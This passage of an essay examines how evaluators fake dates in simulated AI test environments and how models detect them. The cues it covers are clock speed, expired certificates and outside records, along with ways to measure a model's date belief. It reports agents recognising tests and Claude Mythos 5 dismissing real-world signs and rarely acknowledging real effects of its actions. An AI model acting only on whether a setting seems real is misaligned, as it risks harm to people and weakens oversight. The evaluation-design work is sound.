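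The clock also has to run at a believable speed. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, describes runs in which agents treated their environment as simulated, mostly because they noticed that the clock advanced with each tool call. One agent wrote, "Maybe the environment is using a fake timestamp." The study counts these runs separately from those in which an agent suspected an evaluation, because an agent can notice an artificial clock without thinking that the people or the data are invented. The copied office can avoid the problem by setting its clock a year ahead and letting it run at normal speed.

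Some software stops working when the clock is wrong. In May 2024 a developer of Debian, a free operating system, set his clock to 10 June 2028 and rebuilt its software packages. He first had to remove the programs that keep a computer's clock correct and switch off a check for expired package lists. According to Debian's *MBF* (2024), about 50 packages had faults that depended on the date, such as expired certificates in their own tests. The *trackerbug* for openSUSE, another free operating system, records similar failures caused by expired certificates and cookies. Moving the clock by one year would probably break less than Debian's four-year shift did.

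The version numbers would be old for December 2027 but not impossible. The newest program in the office dates from November 2026, so the office's date could not be any earlier. The office would look as though nobody had updated its software for a year, which happens in small companies. The tester could invent newer versions, and Opus 5 would have no memory of the real ones to compare them with. But if it tried to install one, there would be nothing to download.

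The certificates are the first cue to fail. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the companies that issue certificates and the makers of browsers voted to shorten the time for which a public website's certificate can be valid. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule, and the last column here follows from it by counting days:

| Certificate issued | Longest validity | Latest possible expiry |
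|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | Mid-April 2027 |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days | End of September 2027 |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days | Late June 2029 |

A certificate issued on 1 December 2026 can last until 19 June 2027 at most, so every public certificate that exists when the tester copies the office will have expired by the office's date. The agent would get a security error the first time it opened a copied website, and real websites would fail the same way. The Debian developer saw this happen when some of his packages tried to use the internet.

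The tester can fix this by creating a private certificate authority, setting the office's computers to trust it and issuing new certificates. Real companies do the same to inspect their staff's web traffic, so a private authority doesn't prove that the office is a test. But a certificate that appears to come from a public authority has to fit the new limits on certificate lifetimes. By December 2027, no valid public certificate can have a lifetime of more than 100 days, so a 200-day one wouldn't fit the date. The vote on these limits took place in April 2025, more than a year before Opus 5's cutoff, so the model might know the rule.

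News matters less in this office, because an accountant mostly needs tax and exchange rates. Opus 5 couldn't tell whether an exchange rate for November 2027 was invented, but a model trained in 2028 could.

Records kept by outsiders are the hardest to imitate. If the agent asks the bank about a payment from March 2027, the reply has to agree with the invoice, the ledger and the supplier's e-mails. The tester has to write all of these records and can't predict every question the agent will ask. The tester can't use real outside records instead, because they show the real date. A live software registry, for example, would have nothing newer than December 2026.

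Bennett (2003), in *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication*, explains how outside records can help prove when something was made. A photograph of a hostage holding today's newspaper can't be older than the newspaper, and an inventor who publishes an idea can later prove that it is at least as old as the publication. Both methods depend on something that the person whose honesty is in doubt can't control. Bennett also suggests using public information that nobody can predict, such as the last digits of financial figures. A tester in 2026 who fakes the date 30 November 2027 can't include that day's real closing prices.

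The agent in the office can't look those prices up either, unless it has a connection that the tester doesn't control. Although outside records are hard to imitate, the tester can easily withhold them by cutting the office off from the internet and saying that the company's connection is down. The agent may then never find the evidence that would expose the test.

### An authority the model has never seen

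Certificates can also make a real setting look fake to a model. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, created a new set of authorities in September 2025, with names such as YE1 and YR1. Gable (2025) announced them that November in *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates*. After an unplanned delay, Let's Encrypt (2026) began using them for its default certificates on 27 May 2026. A model whose training data end in January 2026 might have read the announcement, but it would have seen very few certificates with these names, even though they were normal by that summer.

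Anthropic has not named the genuine authorities that Claude Mythos 5 failed to recognise, so they may have been different ones. Whichever they were, the model made the mistake of relying on incomplete knowledge. An authority it did not recognise could have been fake, or could have been newer than its training data. Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date and the unknown authorities as separate signs of a staged internet, but it should have expected to see both if time had passed since its training.

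A model could check an authority like YR1 without having heard of it, because the older authorities that Let's Encrypt has used for years signed the new ones. Nobody can forge that signature without the older authority's secret key. The model would still need a trustworthy tool to check the signature, and in a test the tester may control the tool.

### How to measure a date belief

A model that reads "today is 1 December 2027" in its instructions will probably give that date when asked, whether or not it would act on it. Measuring what date it believes therefore requires distinguishing belief in the date from obedience to the instructions. Published studies contain most of the parts of a good measurement, but nobody appears to have combined them.

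A researcher could start with an office that contains no date cues and then add one at a time, such as a clock, a news page or a certificate. Each cue should be tested with several dates, for example half a year before the model's cutoff and a month, a year and ten years after it. Each test should be repeated with several neighbouring days, because changing a date by one day alters some answers at random. The researcher could then give two cues conflicting dates to see which one the model follows.

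The model should give a probability for each possible year instead of a single answer. A common scoring method adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. Suppose that 56 per cent of a model's use falls in 2026 and 44 per cent in 2027. A model with only this information should give those two probabilities, and its average score would be 0.49. A model that always gave 2026, the more likely year, a probability of 100 per cent would average 0.88.

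Asking a model about the date can influence it, so it is better to ask a copy of a paused run and let the original continue undisturbed. Anthropic did this with the models in its incidents and found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a direct question about the internet. Researchers should also ask about the date before and after a summary replaces the earlier text. Mythos 5's rate of acknowledging possible real-world effects had fallen almost to zero, but it jumped to about 40 per cent after the second such summary.

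The next step is to compare the stated probabilities with other signs of what year the model believes it is. In open models, one sign is the year at which the model's verbs change tense, although this may only reflect a grammatical habit. An agent's practical choices are more useful, such as whether it treats a certificate that expires in February 2027 as still valid, or which year it puts in a search for the latest tax rates. A researcher could also let the agent choose a software version, but choosing an old one is weak evidence because careful programmers often avoid new releases.

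The question format that Qian and colleagues used could help here. Each version would appear twice in the list, once described as the newest and once with a note that a newer one has probably come out since. A model that expects time to have passed should choose an option with the note, even if it can't name the newer version.

Fresh copies of the model can judge each cue separately, as Anthropic's copies judged the results of Mythos 5's actions. A researcher who combines their judgements needs to account for cues that aren't independent. Suppose a copy judges each of five file timestamps to be three times as likely if the year is 2027 as if it is 2026. If the timestamps were independent, together they would multiply the odds of 2027 over 2026 by 243. But the same clock produced all five, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

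Fresh copies can also help build tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* uses a copy of the model under test to criticise a simulation and choose the more realistic of two versions. But if that model treats late dates as fictional, it may prefer a test set in an earlier year, and the finished test would then hide the mistake the researcher wanted to find.

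If a new clock date changes only the year the model states, the model is probably repeating what it read. If its probabilities and practical choices change too, that is about as close to a belief as an outsider can observe. The model may also have no settled belief. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 responded to a sign of the real internet by reasoning that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. A model could similarly finish many tasks without deciding what year it is.

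### What developers can do about the date

The simplest option is to give the model no date. Testers can then supply their own without contradicting the developer, and Claude's API allows this. But a model with no date tends to default to a year that is too early, so everyone who builds an app has to remember to add the date.

Most chatbots need the true date, and Claude Opus 5's system prompt includes both the date and a notice about two other Claude models. Anthropic suspended those models in June 2026 to comply with American export controls. *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French page from Anthropic, reproduces the prompt in English. According to the notice, Claude should confirm the suspension if asked and look for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026) thinks the notice is meant to prevent wrong answers about the export controls.

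Elsewhere, the prompt instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't check. This rule addresses the kind of error ChatGPT made when it denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured. The prompt also explains that a user can switch models during a conversation, so an earlier message that gives a different cutoff may be accurate. Without this explanation, a model might take the contradiction for a trick.

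A notice like this can't cover news that comes after it's written. The prompt dates from 24 July 2026, and Opus 5 will be in service for at least a year after that, so Anthropic would have to keep updating the notice. A test set on 1 June would also contain an anachronism if it used this prompt. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the model with and without the notice, so it is unclear how much the notice helps.

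Testers can often use the true date too. Andon Labs rejected this option because a model tested later would not face the same conditions, but a tester can measure how much the date matters by running the same test on one model with several dates. If the results barely change, the tester can still compare a test run with this month's date to one run with last year's. The tester then needs false dates only to study the effect of the date itself, such as whether a model behaves worse after a certain year.

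Developers can also train a model to use the date it reads. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with a system prompt that always said "The current year is 2023". When they gave it other years, the year it stated was off by an average of 0.45 years, compared with 6.82 for the copy trained without the sentence. But a model like that would also accept 1900 from a broken clock, so following the date it reads isn't enough.

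A better aim would be a model that expects months or years to have passed since its cutoff but can still notice an impossible date. The developer could show it tasks dated throughout the years after its cutoff. But those years haven't happened yet when the model is trained, so the developer would have to invent the dates and some of the events around them.

The most ambitious option is a clock that the model can verify. Bennett designed his scheme for video recordings, but a similar one could work for a model. The model would send a random number to an independent time service, which would add the time and sign both. Nobody could reuse an old reply, because the number is new each time, or forge a new one, because only the service has the signing key. Bennett suggests combining several independent sources, so that the result can be trusted if at least one is honest.

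The weak point is again the tool that checks the signature. A tester who controls the model's computer can make a false signature appear valid. To prevent this, the developer would have to check the time on its own servers and give the model the result in a way that nobody else could imitate. Testers could then set a false date only if the developer made an exception for them, and in that case the model could no longer be sure that a verified time was true. Also, if most real tasks had a verified clock, the lack of one would suggest a test.

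### Whether false dates teach models to distrust true ones

False dates may make tests more useful but also make models worse at recognising the present. A model that has often found late dates to be false has reason to doubt the next one, even if it is real.

Running a test doesn't change a model's weights. A model could learn from false dates only if its developer trained it on records of such tests or on similar simulated tasks, or if its training data included descriptions of earlier tests. Papers and blog posts about tests with false dates are already on the internet.

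There is no direct evidence that training a model with false dates makes it doubt true ones. Nobody appears to have trained otherwise identical models, some with true dates and some with false ones, and compared how much they trust a true date. The indirect evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind's work on date confusion shows that training can pass doubts from one model to another, but the researchers did not test whether false dates had caused those doubts.

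By contrast, the copies that van Adrichem and colleagues trained on shifted years gave the shifted year as the present. So false dates don't necessarily make a model suspicious, at least when the dates are consistent and the model is small. Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence about distrust of dates because biased reasoning is a much broader habit.

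The effect probably depends on what the training rewards. If training rewards a model for useful work done under an invented date, the model has little reason to question the date. But if invented dates mostly appear in puzzles, where the model does better by recognising that the scenario is invented, it may learn to treat a late date as a sign of a puzzle.

A developer could test this with three copies of a small open model. The developer would train the first on office tasks with true dates, the second on the same tasks with false but consistent dates, and the third on falsely dated tasks that reward it for detecting a simulation. The developer would then put all three to work in a real office with a correct clock, and compare the probabilities they assign to different years and their practical choices. Until someone runs this experiment, developers can reduce the risk with little effort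 by keeping records of falsely dated tests out of their training data.
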